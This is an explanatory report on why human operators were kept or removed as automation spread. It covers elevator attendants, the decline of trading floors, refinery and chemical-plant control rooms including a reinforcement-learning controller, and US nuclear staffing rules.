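Manufacturers were reassuring the public long before the 1945 strike. In a January 1902 brochure, Otis promised that a child could operate the car safely and included a drawing of a young girl on tiptoe pressing an elevator button. The control panel already had a stop button. Recorded voices did not arrive until nine years after the strike, when Westinghouse installed one in a New York office building.

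Some owners in the 1920s chose "dual control", in which an attendant ran the elevator during the morning, noon and evening rush and passengers operated it at other times. Heavy traffic explains this arrangement better than fear does, because fearful passengers would also have needed an attendant in the quiet hours, when they were most likely to be alone. Gray doesn't say how many buildings used dual control. Not everyone trusted attendants, either. One architectural magazine complained in 1926 that those in apartment houses loafed in the hallways and forgot to stop at the right floor.

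The best evidence that distrust mattered is a 1954 New Yorker article quoted in Gray's *Talking Elevators*. It reported that most elevators going into New York's big new buildings were automatic, but that attendants would run them until owners believed tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. This fits the popular account, but it is only one light-hearted article, and the owners may have had other reasons for keeping attendants, such as wanting to test new equipment. The rapid fall in the number of attendants by 1963 also suggests that most owners did not wait long.

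By then some riders had a different fear, that another passenger would attack them. No police figures showed that crime had risen, but the 1963 news report describes young women who would not board an empty car and waited until half a dozen people were inside. An attendant's presence had protected them. Some newer buildings replaced that protection by putting cameras in their elevators and having the doorman watch the screens.

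Distrust therefore probably kept attendants in some buildings for a few years after 1950. It may also have discouraged manufacturers before then, but that is harder to determine. Sales records by city and year would show whether New York's owners ordered automatic elevators unusually early after the strike. Rents in similar buildings with and without attendants would show how much tenants would pay for reassurance. Without such records, the evidence for distrust is mainly anecdotes about passengers, while the evidence for technical limits comes from patents, engineers and the machines.

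## Trading floors and the pressure of speed

A one-second delay matters more in trading than in running an elevator, because a trader can lose money to someone who reacted sooner. Speed is therefore a plausible reason that the trading floors emptied. In 1975, an individual investor's order took from several minutes to an hour to travel from a branch office to a broker on the exchange floor, according to an official report quoted in Third Way's *The Need For Speed*. By 2010, computers at some American exchanges responded to orders in less than a thousandth of a second, according to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

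Over the same decades, exchanges began to compete for each other's trades, and electronic trading became cheaper than trading in person. In London and New York, these changes mattered at least as much as speed.

### What people on the floor did

Floor brokers at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) acted for customers. A broker with an order to buy 200,000 shares would stand in the crowd where the stock traded and buy in pieces as sellers appeared, because sellers would raise their prices if the broker announced the whole order.

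Each stock also had a specialist, who ran a continuous auction in it. The exchange assigned every stock to a single specialist firm and held that firm responsible for the quality of the market, according to Mondo Visione's *End of the road or new beginning for NYSE specialists*. The specialist matched buyers with sellers, and traded with the firm's own money when there were too few of either. The specialist was therefore a kind of market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell and earns the "spread" between the two prices. Futures exchanges usually had no specialists. Their traders stood in a pit and made offers to one another by shouting and using hand signals, a method called open outcry.

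Brokers and specialists on the trading floor met every day, so they could reward and punish each other. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, review models in which a specialist gives worse terms to a broker who has exploited private information. The threat keeps brokers fairly honest, which makes it safer for everyone to offer good prices.

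### How a computer matches orders

An electronic order book is a list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. The computer ranks them by price and then by time of arrival. Suppose Ann offers to sell 400 shares at $20.02, then Ben offers 300 at $20.01, and then Cara offers 500 at $20.01. If a customer orders 600 shares at the best available price, the computer sells all 300 of Ben's and 300 of Cara's. Ann sells nothing, even though she came first, because her price is higher.

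For routine orders, an electronic order book completely replaces the specialist's matching. This was feasible long before the NYSE adopted it in full. By 2010, shares listed on Nasdaq, the NYSE's main rival, had traded in a highly automated way for more than a decade. A market maker or broker is still needed to buy when nobody else will or to negotiate the sale of a very large block, although either can be a computer program.

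### When a slow quote loses money

A market maker might offer to buy 1,000 shares at $50.00 and to sell 1,000 at $50.02. If the stock is worth $50.01, each ordinary trade earns one cent a share, or $10. Good news then raises the value to $50.10. A person needs at least a couple of tenths of a second to notice the news and withdraw the old offer, but a rival's computer can buy the 1,000 shares at $50.02 in perhaps a thousandth of a second. The market maker has then sold each share for 8 cents less than it is worth and lost $80, the profit on eight ordinary trades.

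If this happens in more than one trade in nine, the market maker loses money overall. Widening the spread would cover the losses but drive customers away. At one trade in five, for example, the market maker must earn 1.8 cents a share on the ordinary trades to break even, which means a spread of 3.6 cents instead of 2. The order book ranks offers by price, so the customers go to a faster market maker who can safely keep the spread at 2 cents.

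A trader's speed matters relative to that of rivals. On the old floor, brokers and specialists had the advantage because they could see an order arrive and then decide what to do, while customers elsewhere could not cancel their orders quickly. Hendershott and Moulton cite research that treats those customers' orders as free options for the floor. Faster electronic access therefore took this advantage away from floor traders and later put them at a disadvantage.

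### London and the German bond contract

In the 1990s, two exchanges offered nearly the same contract, a future on ten-year German government bonds, known as Bunds. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) traded it in a pit. The Deutsche Terminbörse, founded by a group of German banks in 1990, traded it on screens. LIFFE had about 65% of the trading at the start of 1997. By October 1998 the German exchange, by then part of Eurex, had more than 99.9%.

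If faster or better trading had caused this, the screens should have offered better prices before the customers moved. Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*, compared records of individual trades on both exchanges and found that spreads were slightly narrower on LIFFE until the spring of 1998, when it had already lost most of the business. A Bank of England paper by Breedon and Holland (1998), *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, found that trading costs were similar on the two exchanges.

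Fees changed more sharply than spreads. In 1997 LIFFE charged about 66 cents per contract and the German exchange about 33. In January 1998 the German exchange abolished several fixed charges and capped each customer's trading fees, so additional contracts were effectively free for large traders. Its market share rose by 17 percentage points that month, the largest jump of the contest. LIFFE did not cut its own fees until late March. The Independent reported that LIFFE's share was only 19% in April.

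Lower running costs made such fees easier to sustain. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse estimated that the labour and equipment needed to execute a contract cost about three times as much in a pit as on a screen. Once some customers left, others had a reason to follow, because traders prefer the market where they are most likely to find someone to trade with. Pirrong calculates that a cost difference of around 3% was enough to make the whole market move.

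Low cost alone had not been enough, however. For years the German banks sent their own orders to the DTB, which kept it busy enough to be a credible alternative. The DTB could also put screens where its customers were, while traders had to come to the LIFFE pit in person. It installed terminals in London in 1996 and in the United States in 1997, and within months American firms supplied 18% of its Bund trading. Euromoney blamed LIFFE's slow response partly on its ownership, since the members who controlled the exchange were doing well from the existing system.

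Traders in the pit seem to have benefited customers. On days with similar volumes, a trade of a given size moved the price about three and a half times as much on the German exchange's screens as in LIFFE's pit. Pirrong attributes the difference to anonymity, because a trader on a screen can't see whether the other party is likely to be better informed. The estimate is rough, since LIFFE's records of trade sizes were unreliable and Pirrong had to infer the sizes. If it is even approximately right, customers gave up that benefit because screen trading was cheaper. Pirrong did not measure how quickly each exchange executed orders, so speed may have attracted some customers, but the timing of the shift suggests that they moved because of fees.

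LIFFE's floor still led in contracts on short-term interest rates. An exchange spokesperson credited open outcry, and said that the Bund contract was simpler and better suited to the electronic systems of the day. The next year LIFFE announced that it would close those pits too. Floor traders protested that nobody had yet proved the case for going fully electronic, according to The Independent's *Outcry among Liffe traders as Stir pits close*. By its own account on Mondo Visione, LIFFE moved its last products to screens in November 2000. It also won most of the new market in euro interest-rate futures, according to the industry association FIA, so the supposedly complex contracts did not need a pit for long.

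### New York and the order protection rule

The NYSE floor lasted longer, partly because American rules protected its prices. If the floor displayed an offer to sell at $20.00 while an electronic rival displayed $20.01, the rules discouraged the rival from "trading through" the better price, even though the floor's offer was manual and might be gone by the time an order reached it. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which limited this protection to prices at which a computer would execute orders immediately.

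The NYSE responded with its Hybrid Market, which it introduced stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. Computers had been able to execute some orders automatically since 2000, but only up to 1,099 shares at a time. The Hybrid Market raised the limit to one million shares and made automatic execution the default. *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) reports that the time to execute a market order fell from 10 seconds to less than one.

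Floor trading began to decline before the rule took effect. Floor brokers and specialists accounted for more than half of NYSE trading volume at the start of 1999, slightly more than 20% in June 2006 and less than 10% by the middle of 2007. In a sample of 500 stocks, their share fell from 15% to 11% between the month before a stock joined the Hybrid Market and the month after. The earlier decline became noticeable in 2002, when the exchange began to show outsiders its list of waiting orders, which made it easier to trade without a person on the floor. Some of the later decline may have been preparation for the rule, which everyone knew was coming.

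Although the NYSE automated, its share of trading in its listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009, according to the SEC. Without protection for slow quotes, customers could treat several fast exchanges as near substitutes. The effects of speed and competition are hard to separate here because the law had made speed a condition of competing. The comparison with Nasdaq suggests that the machines had been good enough for years and that the old rule helped delay their use.

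Faster trading had drawbacks. Hendershott and Moulton compared the 500 stocks with similar Nasdaq stocks and found that spreads widened after the switch, mainly because traders who posted offers lost more often to better-informed traders. Their 2007 draft also reported more temporary volatility, whereas the published version reported that prices became less noisy. The wider spreads appear in both versions and are consistent with the Bund evidence that people who know each other can trade more cheaply in some respects.

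### The floor closure of March 2020

On 23 March 2020, the NYSE closed its floor because of COVID-19 but, for the first time, kept the electronic market open. Earlier closures, such as the one after the attacks of September 2001, had stopped all trading. The 2020 closure created a natural experiment, since the virus had nothing to do with how well floor traders did their jobs.

*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used the same difference-in-differences method as the telephone studies and compared NYSE stocks with similar Nasdaq stocks. Spreads widened on the NYSE and pricing errors (temporary departures of a stock's price from its estimated value) grew, by 2–6% according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023).

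Brogaard and colleagues studied two partial reopenings of the New York Stock Exchange floor. On 26 May, about 80 floor brokers returned, a quarter of the total, while the market makers who had succeeded the specialists kept working remotely (NYSE, 2020). Some of those market makers came back on 17 June, but the exchange barred them from accepting spoken bids, according to Mondo Visione's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens To Designated Market Makers* (2020). From the differences between these stages, the researchers conclude that people who meet in person share valuable information that algorithms lack.

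*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) is less favourable. It examines the closing auction, which sets each stock's official price at 4 p.m. Most customers had to submit their auction orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could enter, change or cancel theirs until ten seconds before the close. The exchange left the floor brokers' orders out of its published forecasts until 3:55. Before then, the forecasts therefore included only 58% of the eventual auction volume on the NYSE, compared with 98% on Nasdaq, which had no floor brokers.

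When the floor closed, the late orders disappeared. The share of final volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%, and the error in the forecast price fell by roughly a third. Both changes reversed when the brokers came back, while Nasdaq's auctions barely changed over the same period.

These improvements concern the forecast more than the final price. In the 2020 version of the study, the gap between the last price before the close and the closing price widened on the NYSE by about 4 hundredths of a percent while the floor was closed, and only about half of that increase went away after the reopening. Hu and Murphy also checked whether closing prices reversed overnight, which would suggest that they had been wrong, and found no significant change. The later *Management Science* version of *Vestigial Tails?* makes the stronger claim that evidence from the closure supports a causal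 link between the floor's late orders and less efficient closing prices.

The studies may differ partly because they measure different things. A market can have narrower spreads during the day and a worse forecast of its closing price. Hu and Murphy suggest the two are connected, because special access to the auction may subsidize firms that also make markets during the day. But the different hours studied don't fully explain the conflict, because the working paper quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* found that floor trading helped most around the opening and closing auctions.

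The choice of Nasdaq as the comparison may also affect the results, because Nasdaq has more technology companies and the pandemic disrupted many NYSE companies in other ways. Hu and Murphy give this as a possible reason for the wider gaps at the close, and it could also explain some of the wider spreads in the rival study. The reopenings reduce this problem but do not remove it, since the economy was also changing in those months.

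A more basic difficulty is that the closure removed both human judgement and an order type that gave brokers privileges over everyone else. Losing the order type could by itself explain most of Hu and Murphy's results. The two changes can be separated, since an exchange could offer late orders to all its customers electronically, or keep the brokers and publish their orders sooner. Floor brokers could not trade during the closure, but market makers kept working remotely, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) notes, so the closure did not test a market without people. The evidence supports a modest benefit from having people on the floor during the day, but gives little reason to think that their privileges at the close helped other investors.

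Those privileges did help the exchange. Hu and Murphy estimate that the NYSE earned $52–101 million in 2018 from fees on floor brokers' closing orders. That income gives the exchange a reason to keep its floor whether or not the floor improves prices.

### Where human authority went

People still decide what trading programs may do, but they make most of those decisions before trading starts. The Hybrid Market had an early version of this arrangement. If a stock's price moved too far too quickly, automatic execution stopped and the specialist's auction took over. This was much like operation by exception on the regulator's five-level scale. Just after the launch, stocks were in automatic mode 98.9% of the time.

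Modern markets have several such controls.

| Control | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade risk limit | Rejects an order that is too large or far from the market price | Choose the limits in advance |
| Kill switch | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | Decide when to use it, or set an automatic trigger |
| Circuit breaker | Pauses trading after a sharp price move | Use the pause to decide whether to go on |
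| Cancellation of trades | Identifies trades at extreme prices | Decide afterwards which ones to annul |

Supervisors also watch the algorithms as they run. European rules in force since 2018 require trading firms to have a kill switch and to alert the responsible staff within five seconds of a problem. A program can send thousands of orders in five seconds, though that is a short time for a person. Two American failures give some idea of what a supervisor can do in that time.

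### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares in sound companies traded for a cent. The SEC later said that for 20 minutes the markets failed in their basic function of setting prices.

A joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, gave a central role in the flash crash of May 2010 to one firm's order to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. A person had told an algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. As other programs bought and resold the contracts, volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell a similar quantity, partly by hand and partly with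 programs that did consider price and time. The importance of the order is disputed, and US prosecutors later said that a trader in London had contributed to the crash with deceptive orders.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's computer stopped the fall by automatically halting trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Five seconds was too short for anyone to study the situation, but it gave buyers' systems time to return. In the market for individual shares, many firms' programs had shut themselves off and left people to decide what to do. Some tried to trade manually, but the volume was so high that they could follow only a few stocks. People had more success after the event, when exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values.

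The SEC then introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks and required brokers to apply risk limits before sending orders to an exchange. It had proposed the risk-limit rule before the crash.

Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had such limits, but they didn't cover the failure that occurred on 1 August 2012. A technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that handled a certain type of order. The eighth still contained an obsolete function, which the new orders switched on by accident. In 45 minutes, the function turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million and soon had to accept a rescue and then a merger.

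According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff had the permission and skill to intervene but did not know what was wrong. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too and made matters worse.

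The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so even a correct decision after five minutes would have come too late to prevent serious damage. A preset limit that stopped orders automatically could have prevented far more of the loss. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders. The firm ended with about $6.65 billion of positions, so it added an average of about $2.5 million a second, and a working limit would have taken effect within about a second.

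During those 45 minutes, Knight's employees were operators in little more than name, because they lacked the information and the time to change the outcome. The people who had chosen the limits and installed the software had much more control, but they had used it, or failed to use it, before the market opened.

### The floors that remain

Most other floors have closed. CME Group, the Chicago futures exchange, ended open outcry in nearly all its futures in 2015 but left its options pits open (Morrison, 2015). The TRADE's *Farewell open outcry* reports that CME shut those pits in March 2020 and later made the closure permanent, except for options on Eurodollar interest rates. That pit later switched to options on the interest rate that replaced the Eurodollar benchmark. Another Chicago exchange, Cboe, opened a new floor for index options in 2022.

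Fortune (2016) called the London Metal Exchange one of the last bastions of open outcry. Its dealers sit in a circle of red seats, known as the Ring, and trade each metal in five-minute sessions. The exchange closed the Ring during the pandemic and proposed in January 2021 to make the closure permanent. After objections from metal producers, merchants and some members, it reopened the Ring that September but moved closing prices to its electronic system. In 2025, dealers in the Ring were still setting the official prices used in many metal contracts.

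In all these markets, many trades combine several parts. An options customer may want to buy one option, sell two others and pay a single net price. On the London Metal Exchange, a contract can fall due on any business day in the next three months, and customers often swap one date for another. With 60 dates there are 1,770 possible pairs, and most will have no offers waiting at any given moment, so being able to execute a simple order quickly is of little use. Asking a circle of dealers for a price can be quicker than waiting for someone to post one.

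Complexity may not protect these floors permanently. CME closed its futures pits in 2015 even though some traders argued that its screens could not handle certain combinations, such as soybean trades with unusual ratios (Gousgounis and Onur, 2016). CME said it judged the options pits by whether enough customers used them. A floor can fail that test while its traders still handle the hardest orders better than a computer, if the easy orders that paid for the building have already gone.

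## Refineries and chemical plants: operators kept for exceptions

Conditions in refineries and chemical plants usually change more slowly than in markets, so operators often have the time to respond that Knight Capital's staff lacked. Machines have done most of the moment-to-moment work in these plants for decades, yet people still sit in the control rooms day and night. The need to handle exceptions, the rare situations that the machines can't handle, doesn't fully explain why owners keep them, though it is the usual explanation. Hydroelectric stations and offshore platforms have exceptions too, and many of them run with nobody on site.

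### How a control loop works

Most automatic control in a plant consists of feedback loops. A loop measures something, compares it with a target and adjusts a valve or heater to reduce the difference. Suppose a tank with a floor area of one square metre should hold liquid to a depth of 2 metres. Liquid flows in and out at 100 litres a minute, so the level is steady. Then the inflow rises to 120 litres a minute. Each centimetre of depth is 10 litres, so the level starts to rise at 2 centimetres a minute.

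The controller opens the outlet valve in proportion to the error, letting out an extra 4 litres a minute for each centimetre above the target. Once the level is 5 centimetres too high, the outflow matches the inflow and the level stops rising. A second term removes those 5 centimetres by opening the valve further for as long as the error lasts. A third term responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers call the combination proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, traces it to a proposal from 1922.

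A distributed control system runs many loops at once and displays their readings to the operators. An optimiser uses a mathematical model of the plant to choose the loops' targets. For example, it might lower the tank's target level to save heat. Interlocks block an action until certain conditions hold. A separate shutdown system, ideally with its own sensors, closes the inlet if the level reaches, say, 2.8 metres, whatever the other controls are doing.

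A control loop can also hide a fault. If the tank leaks 30 litres a minute while 100 litres a minute flow in, the controller partly closes the outlet until only 70 litres a minute flow through it, and the screen still shows 2 metres. If instead the sensor sticks at 2 metres just before the inflow rises to 120 litres a minute, the controller makes no correction, and a tank 3 metres high overflows after 50 minutes. An operator can catch both faults by comparing the flows in and out, if the screen shows them.

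### What the operators still do

Operators take over when conditions no longer match the assumptions behind the automatic controls. During start-up, tanks are filling and temperatures are far from normal, so settings that suit steady operation may be wrong. During maintenance, operators must decide which equipment to isolate and how to keep the rest running. If a high-level alarm sounds while the level reading looks normal, they must decide which instrument to trust and whether the problem is serious enough to stop the unit.

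Some exceptions are ordinary events, such as rain. According to Yokogawa, rain can cool a distillation column (a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points) so suddenly that experienced operators switch off the automatic control and choose new settings themselves. PID loops work poorly when several disturbances happen together, and optimisers work poorly during rapid vaporisation or a major change in the raw material. Engineers could use these methods to automate the steady running of a chemical plant, but not all of its operation.

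### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that keeping people for the exceptions gives them a job that only someone already controlling the plant could do well. A designer who wants to eliminate the operator automates whatever is possible and leaves an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

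Taking over from automation depends on abilities that people gain by running the process. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing. This skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

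Watching a machine gives operators little of this practice, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The operator also usually takes over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

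Some steps of the argument have better support than others. Yokogawa's account of operators stepping in when it rains, written almost forty years later, fits the claim that people are left with the tasks automation doesn't handle. The evidence that skills fade is less direct, because the plant studies Bainbridge cites compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and did not test the same people before and after years of monitoring. Results on automation and performance were also mixed. In experiments by Ephrath and Young, people did better with manual control of a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

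Even if Bainbridge's argument is right at every step, automation can still make a plant safer. Suppose a manual plant has 100 dangerous upsets a year and its operators mishandle 1% of them, causing one accident a year. Automation cuts the upsets to two a year, but the operators are now out of practice and mishandle 10%. Accidents still fall to one every five years. The argument is therefore a weak reason not to automate, though it does give good reason to doubt that the remaining operator has effective authority.

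Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or having them practice on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses. Written procedures also omit unforeseen faults, and managers rely on operators to handle them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers use training, procedures and automation to suppress variation in how people work, but that few of these measures would succeed if people did not adapt.

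### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 170 others. Operators were starting up a unit that included a tall distillation tower. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB, found that they should not have started the unit, because the tower's level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve were already faulty.

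One high-level alarm went off at 3:05 a.m., about ten hours before the explosion. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reports that the level reading drifted back towards normal from 7:30 a.m. The CSB reported in 2007 that at 1:04 p.m. the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep, while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The instrument measured only the bottom of the tower, and it worked by buoyancy. Once liquid covered it completely, adding more did not change the reading, but heating the liquid made it less dense and so lowered the reading. The operator's screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it, which made it hard to compare the two flows.

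The accident fits Bainbridge's argument only in part. The operators had to diagnose an unusual fault during a start-up, and BP's training included only a two-day course in troubleshooting. But the instruments could have misled a well-practised operator too. The operators lacked information at least as much as skill, so for several hours they were close to nominal operators. A shutdown system with its own working sensor could have stopped the feed without anyone having to doubt the screen.

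More information would not necessarily have helped. In the 11 minutes before a refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded in July 1994, the control system gave its two operators 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. The summary of *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, published by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, criticises the number of alarms and the lack of a process overview on the screens. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so having the authority to stop it was not enough.

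Engineers can fix much of the alarm problem. Romania's largest refinery cut its alarms by more than 95% with new software, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026). Most of the old alarms were presumably not worth an operator's attention, but having fewer alarms doesn't prove that operators handle emergencies better.

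Accidents are a biased sample of what operators do, because they leave out the faults that someone caught in time. Earlier start-ups of the Texas City tower had reached high levels and pressures without disaster, but that history alone doesn't show whether skill or luck prevented one. To measure how often operators prevent harm, a plant would have to log every dangerous fault, including those that someone corrected within seconds. There are better figures for lost production. Nimmo, writing in the trade magazine Control, cites an industry consortium's finding that in most plants that missed their production targets, preventable abnormal situations caused 8–12% of the shortfall. Operators also ran the process below its full potential to make their own work less stressful, so keeping them can reduce output as well as add to the wage bill.

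### Why some sites can run unattended

Bainbridge's advice on shutdown helps explain why other industries could remove their attendants. If stopping is simple and cheap, a machine should stop the process automatically. If the process can wait for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. If it can fail within seconds, as some nuclear reactors can, only an automatic response is fast enough. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so a person or a machine has to keep it stable.

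Three kinds of industrial site now commonly run without attendants.

| Site | After a serious fault | Reason to keep people away | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric station | Gates cut off the water to the turbine | The site is remote and the machinery fairly simple | Controllers elsewhere and a travelling crew |
| Normally unmanned offshore platform | Valves close off the wells | Fires and helicopter flights endanger staff | Operators on another platform or on shore |
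| Ship's engine room certified for unattended periods | Standby machines start, or the engine slows or stops | Engineers can sleep at night and do repairs by day | The engineer on duty, whose cabin has an alarm |

None of these cases strictly counts as removal, because someone still has the job of responding. Ships are the clearest example of how staffing depends on the consequences of stopping. Engineers often leave the engine room empty overnight on the open sea but return when the ship enters port, where an engine failure could run the ship aground.

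Leaving a site unattended can be dangerous when anyone there would have noticed a fault. In December 2005, level sensors at the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric station in Missouri had come loose and read too low. The pumps overfilled the reservoir, and its wall gave way. Nobody was there, but an attendant could have seen the water running over the top. At Texas City, people were on site but could not see the liquid because it was inside a steel tower.

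A refinery can also shut down, but doing so is expensive. After a power failure in June 2026, Mexico's Olmeca refinery brought its units to a safe condition, and its owner was restarting them two days later, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Mexico's Pemex restarting operations at Olmeca refinery after power failure* (2026). An automatic shutdown protects the plant from one exception, but operators must then handle another, the start-up, which is the phase in which the Texas City unit exploded.

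Keeping operators also makes financial sense at a large refinery. Staffing one control-room post around the clock takes about five people, or $500,000 a year at a hypothetical $100,000 each. A refinery that earns $2 million a day would recover that if its operators prevented a single six-hour stoppage each year. At a small hydroelectric station that earns $5,000 a day, the same post would cost 100 days of income. The usual explanation, that operators are kept to handle exceptions, therefore applies only where stopping and restarting is expensive or dangerous. Elsewhere, the machine can stay stopped until someone arrives.

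### Reinforcement learning at a chemical plant

Recent trials have begun to automate some of the remaining manual tasks. One took place in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR at the time and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators at one purification tower had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Conventional controls had not achieved this.

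Yokogawa and the plant's engineers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The program trained on a simulator of the plant, and engineers checked its choices against past operating data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted, which was operation by consent on the five-level scale. After that, the program controlled the valves directly. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. Operators working at their old pace would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

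The program then ran for almost a year before the company formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023). During that time it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. Operators can switch it off at any time, fixed rules limit what it may do, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems work independently of it.

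These results show that a task can stop being an exception once the methods improve. They are weaker evidence about rare events. If a situation requiring a human takeover arose once a year on average, a 35-day trial would have a 91% chance of missing it. Four years of operation would very probably reveal such a situation, but would still have an 82% chance of missing one that arises once every twenty years on average.

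Operators are also likely to become a less reliable fallback. If they switch the program off, they must do a task they once did 96 times a day and now rarely do. The first people to supervise the program had done the work by hand, but their successors may never have done it. Bainbridge raised the same concern in 1983 about automated systems that relied on the skills of former manual operators. One remedy would be to train operators on the simulator that trained the program.

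Later projects have automated tasks closer to the core of the operator's job. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated programs now control a process that removes acidic gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10–15% lower use of amine and steam, and a significant fall in manual intervention. The programs work alongside the plant's existing safety functions.

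Honeywell (2026) demonstrated a system at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, that is designed to detect abnormal situations and act on them for the operator. In several pilots, it predicted trouble an average of 5–10 minutes before the alarms. Honeywell expects each operator to take on a wider range of responsibilities, and less experienced operators to run plants as knowledgeably as veterans. If Bainbridge is right, those operators will need more training than the veterans had, because the system will give them fewer chances to practise.

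## Nuclear control rooms and operators required by law

Federal rules set a minimum crew for each shift at an American nuclear power plant, so its owner has less freedom than a refinery's owner to decide how many operators to keep. This is prescribed presence, a legal duty to have a qualified person there whether or not operating the machine requires one.

The law requiring human operators mostly makes owners of large reactors do what they would probably do anyway. It matters more for very small reactors, where a full crew could cost as much as the reactor.

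### What a large reactor does by itself

A power reactor makes steam with the heat from splitting uranium atoms. Sensors track the rate of the chain reaction and the pressure, temperature and level of the cooling water. If a reading crosses a set limit, the protection system inserts control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the reaction within seconds. Many plants have four separate channels of sensors and shut down when any two detect a problem. If each channel had a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the failures were independent, three or more would fail together about four times in a million, leaving too few to trigger a shutdown. A fault common to every channel, such as a shared calibration error, would make such a failure far more likely.

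A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 30 megawatts two hours later, which is enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. Emergency pumps therefore start automatically when the reactor loses cooling water, and diesel generators start if the plant loses power from the grid.

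Operators do the slower work of starting the reactor, changing its power, testing safety equipment, taking machines out of service for repair and working out what is wrong when readings conflict. They also make decisions with legal consequences. In its 2021 staff paper on advanced reactors, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, listed several, including declaring an emergency, deciding whether safety equipment is fit for use, and authorising a departure from the plant's licence when needed to protect the public.

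### The minimum crew

The main US rules are in paragraphs (i) to (m) of regulation 10 CFR 50.54. Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate the controls, and a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. That operator must consent before anyone uses other equipment that could affect the reactor's power. Senior operators, who hold a higher licence, direct the others.

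Paragraph (m) requires at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift for a single running reactor, with one of the senior operators in the control room. Two running reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators. The regulation's staffing table has no entry for three or more reactors run from one room.

Each operator also needs a personal licence. At existing plants, the regulator administers and grades the first examination (NRC, 2026).

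### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and within seconds the reactor shut itself down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

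Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators were trained to avoid overfilling the system, and their gauge showed a high water level, so they cut the flow sharply. The gauge was misleading because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water towards it. The leak lasted more than two hours, until someone closed a second valve on the same pipe. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped from the plant.

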